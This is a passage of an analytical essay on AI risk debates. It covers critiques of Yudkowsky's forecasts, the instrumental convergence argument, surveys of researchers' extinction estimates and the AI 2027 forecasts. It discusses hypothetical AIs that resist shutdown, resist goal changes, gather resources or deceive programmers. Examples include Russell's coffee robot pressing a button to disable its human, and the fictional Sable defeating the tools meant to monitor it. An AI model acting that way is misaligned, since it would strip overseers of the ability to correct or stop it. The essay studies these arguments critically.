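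Clara Collier also had to correct the review's claim that the book relied on "FOOM", a nickname for an extremely rapid rise in an AI's abilities. Replying to a response on LessWrong, Collier agreed that this was the most extreme of several possible wordings and "not accurate". Collier still thought the argument needed a sharp break between the first AGI and earlier systems, because without one, researchers could learn from the failures of today's neural networks and apply the lessons to later ones.

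Much of the exchange was about Sable, the fictional AI in the book. Collier wrote that Sable "develops neuralese", meaning it begins to reason in strings of numbers instead of words. Another commenter pointed out that Sable's engineers had built this ability in, and that the book says its new thoughts aren't really unprecedented. A third accepted the correction but thought Collier's argument could be repaired, because Sable later develops a way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats the tools meant to monitor it. Collier's error exaggerated a discontinuity that does exist in the story.

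### Garfinkel's list of predictions

A single mistaken expectation about neural networks is weak evidence of how reliable Yudkowsky's forecasts are in general. In a 2022 EA Forum post on this wider question, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other established researchers. He cited dramatic predictions that seemed wrong or overconfident, including Yudkowsky's belief, around the age of twenty, that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade or so.

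Garfinkel had warned readers that the examples were "cherry-picked". After a long discussion, he commented that the post's central claim was "importantly under-supported", because he hadn't properly weighed Yudkowsky's errors against his early work on AI risk. He thought he should either have defended the claim in more depth or presented the post only as some evidence about reliability.

He also explained how he chose the examples. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the field's history, and had formed the impression that a confident, dramatic belief guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He meant to argue this directly and used the first examples that came to mind. He then realised that they could easily be a biased sample and that a more thorough search might turn up successes, so he dropped the claim that they were representative.

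Garfinkel also wanted to clarify one of his examples, a criticism of Yudkowsky's views on rapid AI progress. It was about overconfidence in the early 2000s, when the arguments still had large gaps. He considered removing another example about "coherence arguments", which try to show that a rational agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility, because commenters had shown him a more favourable reading of how Yudkowsky used them.

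Garfinkel stood by his broader criticism. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions", and that the nanotechnology forecast mattered because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's current warnings about AI. One critic replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that many people with cleaner records had made no bold claims. Garfinkel answered that thinking originally and estimating probabilities accurately are different abilities.

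Both points are reasonable, but a list of mistakes can't show how often someone is wrong. Five failed predictions would be a worse record for Yudkowsky if he had made six than if he had made sixty. Garfinkel said he hadn't wanted to spend the time on a full accounting.

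## Do AI safety researchers assume machines will want power?

Some arguments about AI risk are meant to hold whether general AI comes from hand-written rules or neural networks. The best known is that a capable machine would try to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Writers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals may converge on the same instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues in order to achieve another, as when people save money to buy a house.

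Critics have often described the argument about machines seeking power as a belief that intelligent machines will naturally want to dominate people. The texts that introduced the argument don't assume that, though some critics who misdescribed it also raised good objections.

### The argument in Omohundro and Bostrom

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would have certain drives, including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

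Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, explained the idea with chess. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. If more computers or more copies of itself would help it play, it should try to get those too. It should also resist changes to its goal. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, the robot would object if someone tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

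Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the thesis more cautiously. He argued that some things improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower sometimes resists. He pointed out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to. The paper opens by warning against expecting human-like passions in machines.

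The argument needs several premises:

- The system has a goal, and chooses actions by predicting how well they will serve it.
- The goal extends into the future, so the system can do more for it by continuing to exist. Omohundro made an exception for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off.
- The system knows enough about its situation to see that people could switch it off, or that more resources would help.
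- The benefits outweigh the costs. Bostrom noted that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it cheaply, or that has equally powerful rivals.
- Nothing in the system's goals or design counteracts the tendency.

If all of these hold, the system has a reason to protect itself and gather resources even if it values neither for its own sake. It has a reason to harm people only if it expects to succeed and they are either in its way or have something it could use. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as that produced the most digits, but its behaviour would take "a sinister turn" once it expected to calculate more by destroying them.

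Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) disputes the premise about what the system knows. It argues that a program's goals have meaning only inside the space the program searches. A chess program that considers only moves on a board cannot represent someone unplugging it. This is a good objection to Omohundro's example if the robot is an ordinary chess program. But the post also says his paper is about the kind of AI we already have, whereas his abstract refers to "sufficiently advanced" systems.

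### Kinds of straw man

In *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, Talisse and Aikin (2006) added the selection form of the straw man to the familiar representation form. As *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) summarises the distinction, a critic commits the representation form by misrepresenting the strength of an opponent's specific argument, and the selection form by picking a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresenting the strength of the opposition as a whole. A critic can commit the selection form while quoting everyone accurately.

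*Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a conference paper on the same subject, also describes the "hollow man", in which a critic invents a silly view and attributes it to unnamed people. It points out that none of these tactics is always a fallacy. Answering a bad argument is useful if many people believe it, as long as the critic doesn't imply that the other side has no better arguments.

### Pinker's and LeCun's versions

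In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker gave a version of this claim that others later repeated. He wrote that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence and assume that superhumanly intelligent robots would "develop goals like deposing their masters". He didn't name anyone who assumed this. As a description of Omohundro's or Bostrom's views, it would be a straw man of the representation form. His reply to the dystopias, that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", is very close to Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence doesn't determine goals.

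The same essay contains a real objection. Pinker considered an AI so good at pursuing one goal, such as commandeering energy, that it would trample on others, such as human safety. He replied that engineers would build in safeguards, as they do with table saws, and that slow progress would leave plenty of time for testing. His reply challenges the premise that nothing counteracts the tendency. AI has since advanced much faster than Pinker expected, so engineers have less time for testing than he assumed, but they can still build safeguards.

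Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, adapted from Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, traces the fear of AI partly to "a Nietzschean will to power". Pinker then described the danger of AIs pursuing a badly chosen goal as "a new digital apocalypse" that people spotted once evil robots began to seem "too kitschy to take seriously". Omohundro's abstract begins with the warning that AI systems with harmless goals may not be harmless, but a reader of Pinker's account could easily conclude that researchers had retreated to this argument after losing the one about a will to power.

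Pinker objected that nobody clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control of the world without testing it. He also argued that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so a machine that pursued one goal whatever the consequences wouldn't be intelligent. Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which a machine with a single crude goal could have. Pinker's definition doesn't show that such a machine is impossible to build.

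In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), the science writer Michael Shermer quoted Pinker's "alpha-male" sentence to support a claim about what doomsday scenarios "often" assume. A reader who checked the quotation would find Pinker's description of the view but no one who held it. Greenberg found the same problem in medicine, where reviews cited other reviews instead of experiments.

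The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (26 September 2019) that people "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance", and that AI has no survival instinct because it didn't evolve. Their examples of AI takeover are HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet from the *Terminator* films. Their criticism may be fair to the films, but the article is an example of the selection form because it offers that criticism as a reason to dismiss accidental AI takeover in general, without mentioning Omohundro's or Bostrom's argument.

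In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, pointed out that even if evolution can produce a survival instinct, it doesn't follow that nothing else can. But he thought the article he was criticizing raised at least one good point: since people choose an AI's objective, why must that objective encourage it to seek power?

### The Facebook exchange

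LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and several well-known researchers replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion. One commenter, Elliot Olds, wrote that an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist shutdown and try to become more powerful, "unless we do something special to counteract this". Olds told LeCun he had never seen him address this point directly.

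Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, then described a toy Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. In it, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that switches off the human.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the human switches off the robot with probability *p*, and pressing the button carries no penalty. Leaving the human alone is worth 1 − *p* on average, while pressing the button is worth 1, so the best plan is to press it, however small *p* is. Russell stressed that this result does not depend on hatred, a desire for power or a built-in survival instinct.

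The result changes if pressing the button lowers the robot's payoff by *c*, perhaps because the designers penalised harm to people or because others would retaliate. Pressing is then worth 1 − *c*, so the robot presses only if *p* is greater than *c*. With a 1% chance of being switched off and *c* = 0.5, it doesn't press. Russell's mathematics is right for the problem he described, and the disagreement was mostly about whether real designers would include the penalties that matter.

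Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, asked LeCun to respond. LeCun restated the argument accurately, saying that a robot "can't fetch you coffee if it's dead" and so would develop self-preservation as a sub-goal. He thought this would matter only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". His five replies were all real objections.

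| LeCun's reply | What it disputes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to stay on | Whether the goal extends into the future | The robot could still resist before delivery, and Bostrom thought an AI asked for only 32 paperclips might go on checking them indefinitely |
| Designers would put safeguards in the objective | Whether anything counteracts the tendency | Russell saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance |
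| People could add new terms to the objective later | Whether they could correct a mistake | An AI that plans ahead has a reason to resist changes to its goal |
| Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack | Whether it could expect to win | It might prevent or survive the attack |
| A second machine could be built solely to defeat it | Whether it could expect to win | Bengio took Russell to mean that the second machine could have a bad objective too |

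LeCun compared the argument to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. Omohundro could accept much of this, since he had said the drives would appear "unless explicitly counteracted". In 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that aligning an AI's goals with human values was "extremely hard", but warned that simple fixes tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

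Russell offered Facebook as an example of a powerful system with the wrong objective, because the company had once maximised clicks. LeCun thought the example showed that people can correct such mistakes, since Facebook had stopped maximising clicks. Bengio worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. LeCun eventually suggested that they all agreed objectives must be easy to update. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could change. This disagreement is much more precise than the one in his article.

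LeCun also wrote that current AI systems weren't autonomous, and that developers trained them to optimise an objective but the systems then carried out the task without regard to it. Many AI systems now plan and act on their own, so his first point is weaker than it was in 2019, but the second is still important. Turner's review now opens with a warning against treating a reward function as specifying an AI's goal, because rewards shape a system during training and don't necessarily become what it pursues. A trained network therefore might not maximise its reward, whereas Russell's robot does so by definition.

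Turner had spent that summer trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists, but still called the debate "really, really confused". He thought both sides should have been discussing how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy, given their beliefs about the objectives an AI might have.

### How the defenders described their critics

LeCun quoted an earlier *Vanity Fair* interview in which Russell said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, and that if you threaten it on its way to get coffee, "it's going to kill you". Russell's statement leaves out Omohundro's exceptions and presents as certain what Bostrom described as a tendency. LeCun said Russell had called him stupid in the interview. The passage LeCun quoted doesn't contain that word, but in it Russell says that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms".

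On Facebook, Russell and LeCun also misstated each other's views. Russell wrote that, according to LeCun, only "extremely stupid" people would give a very powerful machine the wrong objective, and he treated Facebook's use of clicks as a refutation. LeCun had said it would be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and he accepted that designing objectives is hard and that there would be mistakes. LeCun accused Russell of "arguing that emotions of survival etc will inevitably lead to dangerous behavior", just after Russell had said that the danger had nothing to do with emotions.

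Omohundro's complaints about his critics are harder to check because he didn't name them. In 2016 he wrote that people had dismissed his argument as anthropomorphic or as insufficiently "feminine". At least one critic had said something similar. A year earlier, Pinker had suggested that AI might "naturally develop along female lines", without any wish to dominate.

In a 2020 discussion for the Future of Life Institute, Russell told Pinker that he knew of no "serious thinkers" on existential risk who believed that a will to dominance was the problem. Pinker had described that belief as one kind of AI risk scenario. But he had also stated and rejected the argument that a system must "maximize your own survival at all costs" as a sub-goal. He said that his iPhone doesn't resist when he drops it in the toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony.

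These examples count against the claim that every intelligent system must preserve itself, but not against Bostrom's version. A phone doesn't plan, and the bee's death serves what Pinker himself described as its goal. Still, it would be unfair to substitute Bostrom's careful wording and then accuse Pinker of having invented the stronger claim, since Russell had told *Vanity Fair* something close to it. *Don't Feed The Trolls* calls this kind of improvement an "iron man", and counts it as a fallacy when it makes earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man.

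Pinker also objected that the frightening scenarios all involve machines with a single goal. Russell answered that any set of goals amounts to one ranking of possible futures, and that people will always leave something out when they list their goals. Nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, for example, but many would be upset if an AI turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimiser tends to push whatever is missing from the list to an extreme if that helps achieve the listed goals. Pinker doubted that anyone would give such a machine control without testing it. Russell thought it optimistic to rely on testing, and noted that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a bug.

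Some later criticism of Pinker overlooked this conversation. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, one forum user complained that he had debated AI for years "without showing a familiarity" with ideas such as instrumental convergence, and another thought he might not have read about it. But he had explained and rejected the argument in 2020. The users were reacting to his new remark about AI developing "an alpha-male lust for domination", so it is understandable that they thought he didn't know the argument.

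Pinker had misrepresented Russell's position too. *Enlightenment Now* listed Russell among AI researchers who dismissed the existential threat. When the writer Phil Torres objected, Pinker replied in an email that Russell had written that "there are reasons for optimism" (*A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, Why Evolution Is True, 2019). Russell did tell Pinker in 2020 that he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. But one of his reasons was that people would probably see early warnings and respond to them, and he insisted that researchers had to discuss the danger to prevent it. Someone can be optimistic for that reason and still take the threat seriously.

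### Caplan's point-by-point answer

An exchange from March 2016 shows a better way to find out what a critic rejects. Yudkowsky listed four statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which ones he denied, and Caplan responded to each.

| Yudkowsky's statement, in brief | Caplan's answer |
|---|---|
| Intelligence can serve almost any goal, and AIs are not automatically nice | Agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest too full of jargon to judge |
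| An AI can harm people without hating them, and will seek resources and hide its intentions | "Agree" |
| AI could gain abilities very quickly or become far more capable than people | Disagreed "at least in spirit", and asked for a probability and a time frame |
| Together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem | Disagreed, because "not automatically nice" was a "flimsy reason to worry" |

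Caplan accepted instrumental convergence but not the conclusion drawn from it. He thought the argument needed a stronger first premise, that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found this premise plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and those AIs frightened him no more than the governments themselves did.

In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that probabilities matter, not mere possibility. He declined to name a year, but said he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years. He then asked Caplan to choose between three reasons for not worrying: that even a smarter-than-human paperclip maximizer wouldn't be dangerous, that AIs wouldn't become much smarter than people, or that nobody would build such an AI by accident. Another commenter noticed a tension in Caplan's answers, because he had agreed that AIs with ordinary goals would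 seek resources and deceive their programmers, which would mean that people could create a dangerous one without meaning to.

The exchange didn't settle the question, and Caplan's complaint about jargon shows that a list of premises helps only if the critic can understand it. But neither man had to guess what the other believed, and within a few paragraphs they narrowed the dispute to how capable AIs would become and whether dangerous ones could arise by accident.

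### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Two criticisms from 2025, both discussed earlier, concern the goals AIs will have. Collier points to their training on human writing, and Barnett and his co-authors complain that people discount an AI's good behaviour. Neither criticism depends on the idea that safety researchers expect machines to lust for power. Both are objections to the argument's premises, because an AI that really cared about people would have a reason not to gather resources at their expense.

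LeCun and Bengio also disagreed about goals in February 2026. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post on the dispute, reproduces what appears to be LeCun's account of Bengio's views. According to this account, Bengio said at a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could bias them in dangerous ways by giving them "drives and desires". That wording could still suggest human urges, but the danger it describes comes from goals rather than from intelligence, as in Omohundro's argument. Bengio's proposal would remove the argument's first premise, while LeCun proposed in 2019 to keep the objective and add safeguards to it.

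## "Half of AI researchers": how a survey answer lost its details

The Facebook argument between LeCun, Russell and Bengio showed the views of only a few well-known people in AI. A research group called AI Impacts has tried to find out what the rest of the field thinks through a series of surveys. In 2023 people began repeating one result as a single sentence: half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that AI will drive humanity extinct.

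The sentence comes from a real survey question, to which half the respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. But only 162 people answered that question, it covered other outcomes besides extinction, and a more general question had a lower median answer.

### Three questions about catastrophe

AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 researchers for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. All had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. Each person saw only a random selection of the questions.

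One question asked people to assume that machines would some day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Two more questions, put to smaller groups, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in one question and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the other.

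| Question | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" effect | Not in the report | 5% | 48% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 149 | 5% | Not in the report |
| Failure to control AI causes extinction or similar | 162 | 10% | 50% |

AI Impacts' report doesn't give the number of answers to the two extinction questions. The counts come from a critical Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, which also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell noting that only 81 people put the probability at 10% or higher. Those 81 are half of the 162 people who answered one of the questions.

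The two medians are inconsistent. Extinction through a failure to control AI is one kind of extinction through AI, so it can't be more probable, yet its median was twice as high. AI Impacts suggested that this could be noise, since different people answered each question. It could also come from the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely when it matches a picture they already have. The popular sentence is based on the question with the higher median.

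### How the sentence changed

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk in 2023 called "The A.I. Dilemma". The transcript, the Center's *The Ai Dilemma*, opens with the claim that "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" that humans will "go extinct from our inability to control AI". The number and the cause do come from the same survey question, but the claim attributes the respondents' answers to AI researchers in general and omits the question's wording about disempowerment. Someone who expected humanity to survive under the permanent control of machines could still have answered 10%.

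Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also wrote a 2023 *New York Times* essay whose title begins "You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill". The essay restored the disempowerment clause but changed other details. It reported that over 700 people were surveyed, but not how few had answered this question. It also attributed the danger to future AI systems in general, not to a failure to control them. That wording is close to the question with a median of 5%, but "half" and "10 percent" came from the question about failure to control AI.

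The news anchor Lester Holt was more careful when he interviewed the pair on NBC. In the transcript in *Video Link*, Holt says that "nearly half" of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". His figure matches the 48% in the first row of the table, but he leaves out the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Raskin then asked viewers to imagine boarding an airplane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone.

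The comparison makes the number easy to grasp, but it makes the estimates sound better informed than they were. Engineers who built an airplane can inspect it and know how similar airplanes have performed. The researchers were guessing about machines nobody had built, and most of the people AI Impacts asked never replied.

### From 4,271 invitations to 81 people

The sentence is based on answers from 81 people, 1.9% of those AI Impacts invited. Saying that 1.9% of researchers are worried would be a worse mistake than saying "half", because it would count everyone who didn't answer the question as unconcerned. The number shrank in two stages, which have very different effects.

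The second stage, from 738 replies to 162 answers, does little to distort the result. The survey software selected who would see the question, so the 162 should resemble the others who replied. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so if everyone who replied had answered the question, the share giving 10% or more would probably have been between 42% and 58%.

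The first stage is more serious because people chose whether to reply. If those who reply hold different views from those who don't, the result has non-response bias, which a larger sample won't correct. Suppose half of the 738 who replied, or 369 people, would have given 10% or more. The true share among all 4,271 people invited could then be anywhere from 9%, if none of the other 3,533 would have given 10% or more, to 91%, if all of them would have.

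Neither extreme is plausible, but a moderate bias could still matter. Suppose researchers who would answer 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, with response rates of 26% and 13%. An even split in the replies would then mean that only a third of those invited would answer 10% or more. If they were instead half as likely to reply as everyone else, the same split would mean that two thirds would.

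*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, they answered a slightly modified version of the question about AI advances. Their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Self-selection may explain much of the gap. Other possible reasons given in the paper include the change in wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

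AI Impacts didn't recruit from an audience like that. The introduction to its 2022 questionnaire describes the project as a study of progress in artificial intelligence and doesn't mention extinction.

### The critics and AI Impacts' reply

Techdirt objected to the low response rate, the small number of answers and the lack of peer review, and pointed out that some of the 81 were students. It thought it "quite a stretch" to turn those 81 people into half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members. Techdirt also wrongly said that AI Impacts contacted conference attendees, when it contacted authors of papers. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Mathias Sundin complained that the physicist Max Tegmark, Harris, Harari and others were repeating a false claim.

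Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with data from the 2023 survey. She wrote that, contrary to what some critics assumed, people hadn't skipped the extinction questions in large numbers. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. As for peer review, a journal had published the nearly identical 2016 survey, and one has since published the 2023 paper too.

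Her best evidence on non-response bias comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about extinction, yet their median was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest, which is a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety.

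This is a good defence of the 5% median, but the popular sentence is about the share who gave 10% or more, which Grace doesn't report for the less interested group. The median can stay at 5% while the share who gave 10% or more changes a lot. The check also misses researchers who refused to take part because they disliked the topic. Based on an informal poll, Grace thought people avoiding the survey because of their opinions might make up about 10% of those who didn't reply. If that had been true in 2022, and all of them would have answered below 10% while the other non-respondents would have answered like the people who replied, the share would fall only from 50% to 46%.

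Other differences in response rates push the results in both directions. Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, but those who replied gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

Critics also questioned the group's motives. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of that movement, and that some researchers suspected this had influenced how it framed the questions. Grace replied that such work is easy to fund, so she had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents, at $50 each, to raise the response rate. Her reply makes deliberate bias seem unlikely, but it is a weaker answer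 to the complaint about framing, because an honest researcher interested in extinction will still ask about it more than others would.

It is also hard to know what people mean when they write "5%". Grace discusses a 2023 study by other researchers in which people saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower, a drop that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Grace knows of only one study that found this effect, and she argues that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Still, she advises treating all the numbers as rough estimates.

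Grace agrees with the critics about the missing clause. She writes that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents were thinking of other catastrophes, and that some mentioned other outcomes in their written comments.

### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey with authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. It contacted around 20,000 people, received 2,778 responses (about 15%), and released the results in January 2024. The medians were again 10% for the question about control and 5% for the others. The gap between the two extinction questions probably wasn't noise, since it reappeared in a much larger sample.

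Of those who answered the "extremely bad" question, 38% put the chance at 10% or more, down from 48% in 2022, and the average answer fell from 14% to 9%. Some of the change may be because the survey invited a wider group of researchers. For the extinction questions, which now included one about the next 100 years, the share answering 10% or more ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. The 51.4% figure must be for the question about control, because the others had medians of 5%.

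The talk's version of the popular sentence is therefore closer to the evidence than it was in 2023. Several hundred people have now answered the question about control, and slightly more than half of them put the probability at 10% or higher. The shorter version, that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction from AI, is now further from the evidence. Both versions still need the words "who replied" and "or similar".

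Even the survey's preprint and published paper word the result differently. IFLScience quotes the preprint as describing the 51.4% as giving "a greater than 10 percent chance", and DailyAI reproduces a post in which AI Impacts wrote "over 10%". If the median is exactly 10%, no more than half the answers can be above it, so the 51.4% must include people who answered 10%. The published paper's abstract correctly uses "at least".

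News stories introduced other errors, some of which made researchers sound less worried. Gizmodo reported that roughly half of the optimists gave a "non-zero" chance of a bad outcome, when 48% of them had given at least 5%. IFLScience called the 5% median a mean. A few high answers can raise a mean substantially without moving the median. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60%, the median would be 5% and the mean 14.3%, and four of the ten would have given 10% or more.

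A writer can therefore make the same answers sound mild or alarming without misquoting a number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI researchers estimate "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". It omits the median, which was 5%, and doesn't mention that the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, reports the result more carefully. It attributes the 38% to "survey respondents", quotes the phrase "extremely bad" and includes the condition that AI can outperform humans on all tasks. But the same passage begins by claiming "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. The 38% doesn't establish a consensus, though a respondent who put the probability at 5% might also call the threat significant.

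### Newer surveys

A team at University College London surveyed more researchers than AI Impacts had, but asked about different things. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 4,260 people answered in the summer of 2024 and that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI. Grace puts the response rate at 4%, so non-response could have distorted the results even more.

The London team asked people what worried them most about AI and sorted the written answers by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". But asking for people's main worry can't show whether they are also concerned about extinction. A researcher might give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation as their main worry, because it is already happening.

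*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. This suggests widespread concern, but the result can't be converted into a probability of extinction, because someone could want a slowdown over job losses or cyberattacks.

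AI Impacts ran its own survey again in 2024, and in the FAQ Grace described the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports how 241 language models answered the question about AI advances. It still compares their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the question in October 2023.

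## AI 2027: how a scenario was read as a prediction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story about the next few years, at times month by month, whereas AI Impacts collected short answers from thousands of researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. His co-authors were Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text in a livelier style. They published it online on 3 April 2025.

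In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research. It automates coding by March 2027, and by the end of that year its AIs surpass people at every task. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, and in mid-2030 an AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

By January 2026 the magazine *Inc* had run an article headed "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) disputes it, along with other articles. The headline is wrong even about the story, since humanity survives 2027 in both of the scenario's endings. A more common mistake is to read AI 2027 as a confident prediction that superhuman AI would arrive that year.

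### The milestone and its dates

In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". Roughly, this is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Under the full definition, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power, and each copy must work 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need to run 6,000 copies at that speed.

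An AI could meet this definition of a superhuman coder without being good at choosing which experiments to run, so a date for a superhuman coder isn't a date for AGI, still less for superintelligence. These milestones are easy to mistake for one another because the scenario places them all within about a year.

The forecasters used two models. One extended a trend in the length of tasks AIs can complete. The other estimated when AIs would master a set of AI research problems, and how much longer they would then take to do real work at a company. Each forecaster also made an overall forecast that allowed for factors the models left out. The table shows their median dates for a superhuman coder, with 80% ranges for the overall forecasts.

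| Forecaster | Task-length model | Research-problem model | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch, a forecasting group | None | 2032 | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland's range originally ended at 2050, and he changed it four days after publication. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy of the supplement on the Alignment Forum, has the same overall medians but not the site's later notes. Three of the five model results had a median of 2027, so a reader could find that year in the supplement. But only the overall forecasts were meant to describe the real world, and their medians were all later.

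Of these forecasters, only Lifland was an author of the scenario. Alexander described the other authors' views in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. Other members of the team, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander didn't give separate dates for Larsen or Dean.

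### Most likely year and median year

The mode of a forecast like this is the single most likely year. The median is the year in which the total chance reaches 50%. They can be several years apart, as in this invented forecast:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 13% | 33% |
| 2029 | 11% | 44% |
| 2030 | 9% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 22% | 75% |
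| After 2035 | 25% | 100% |

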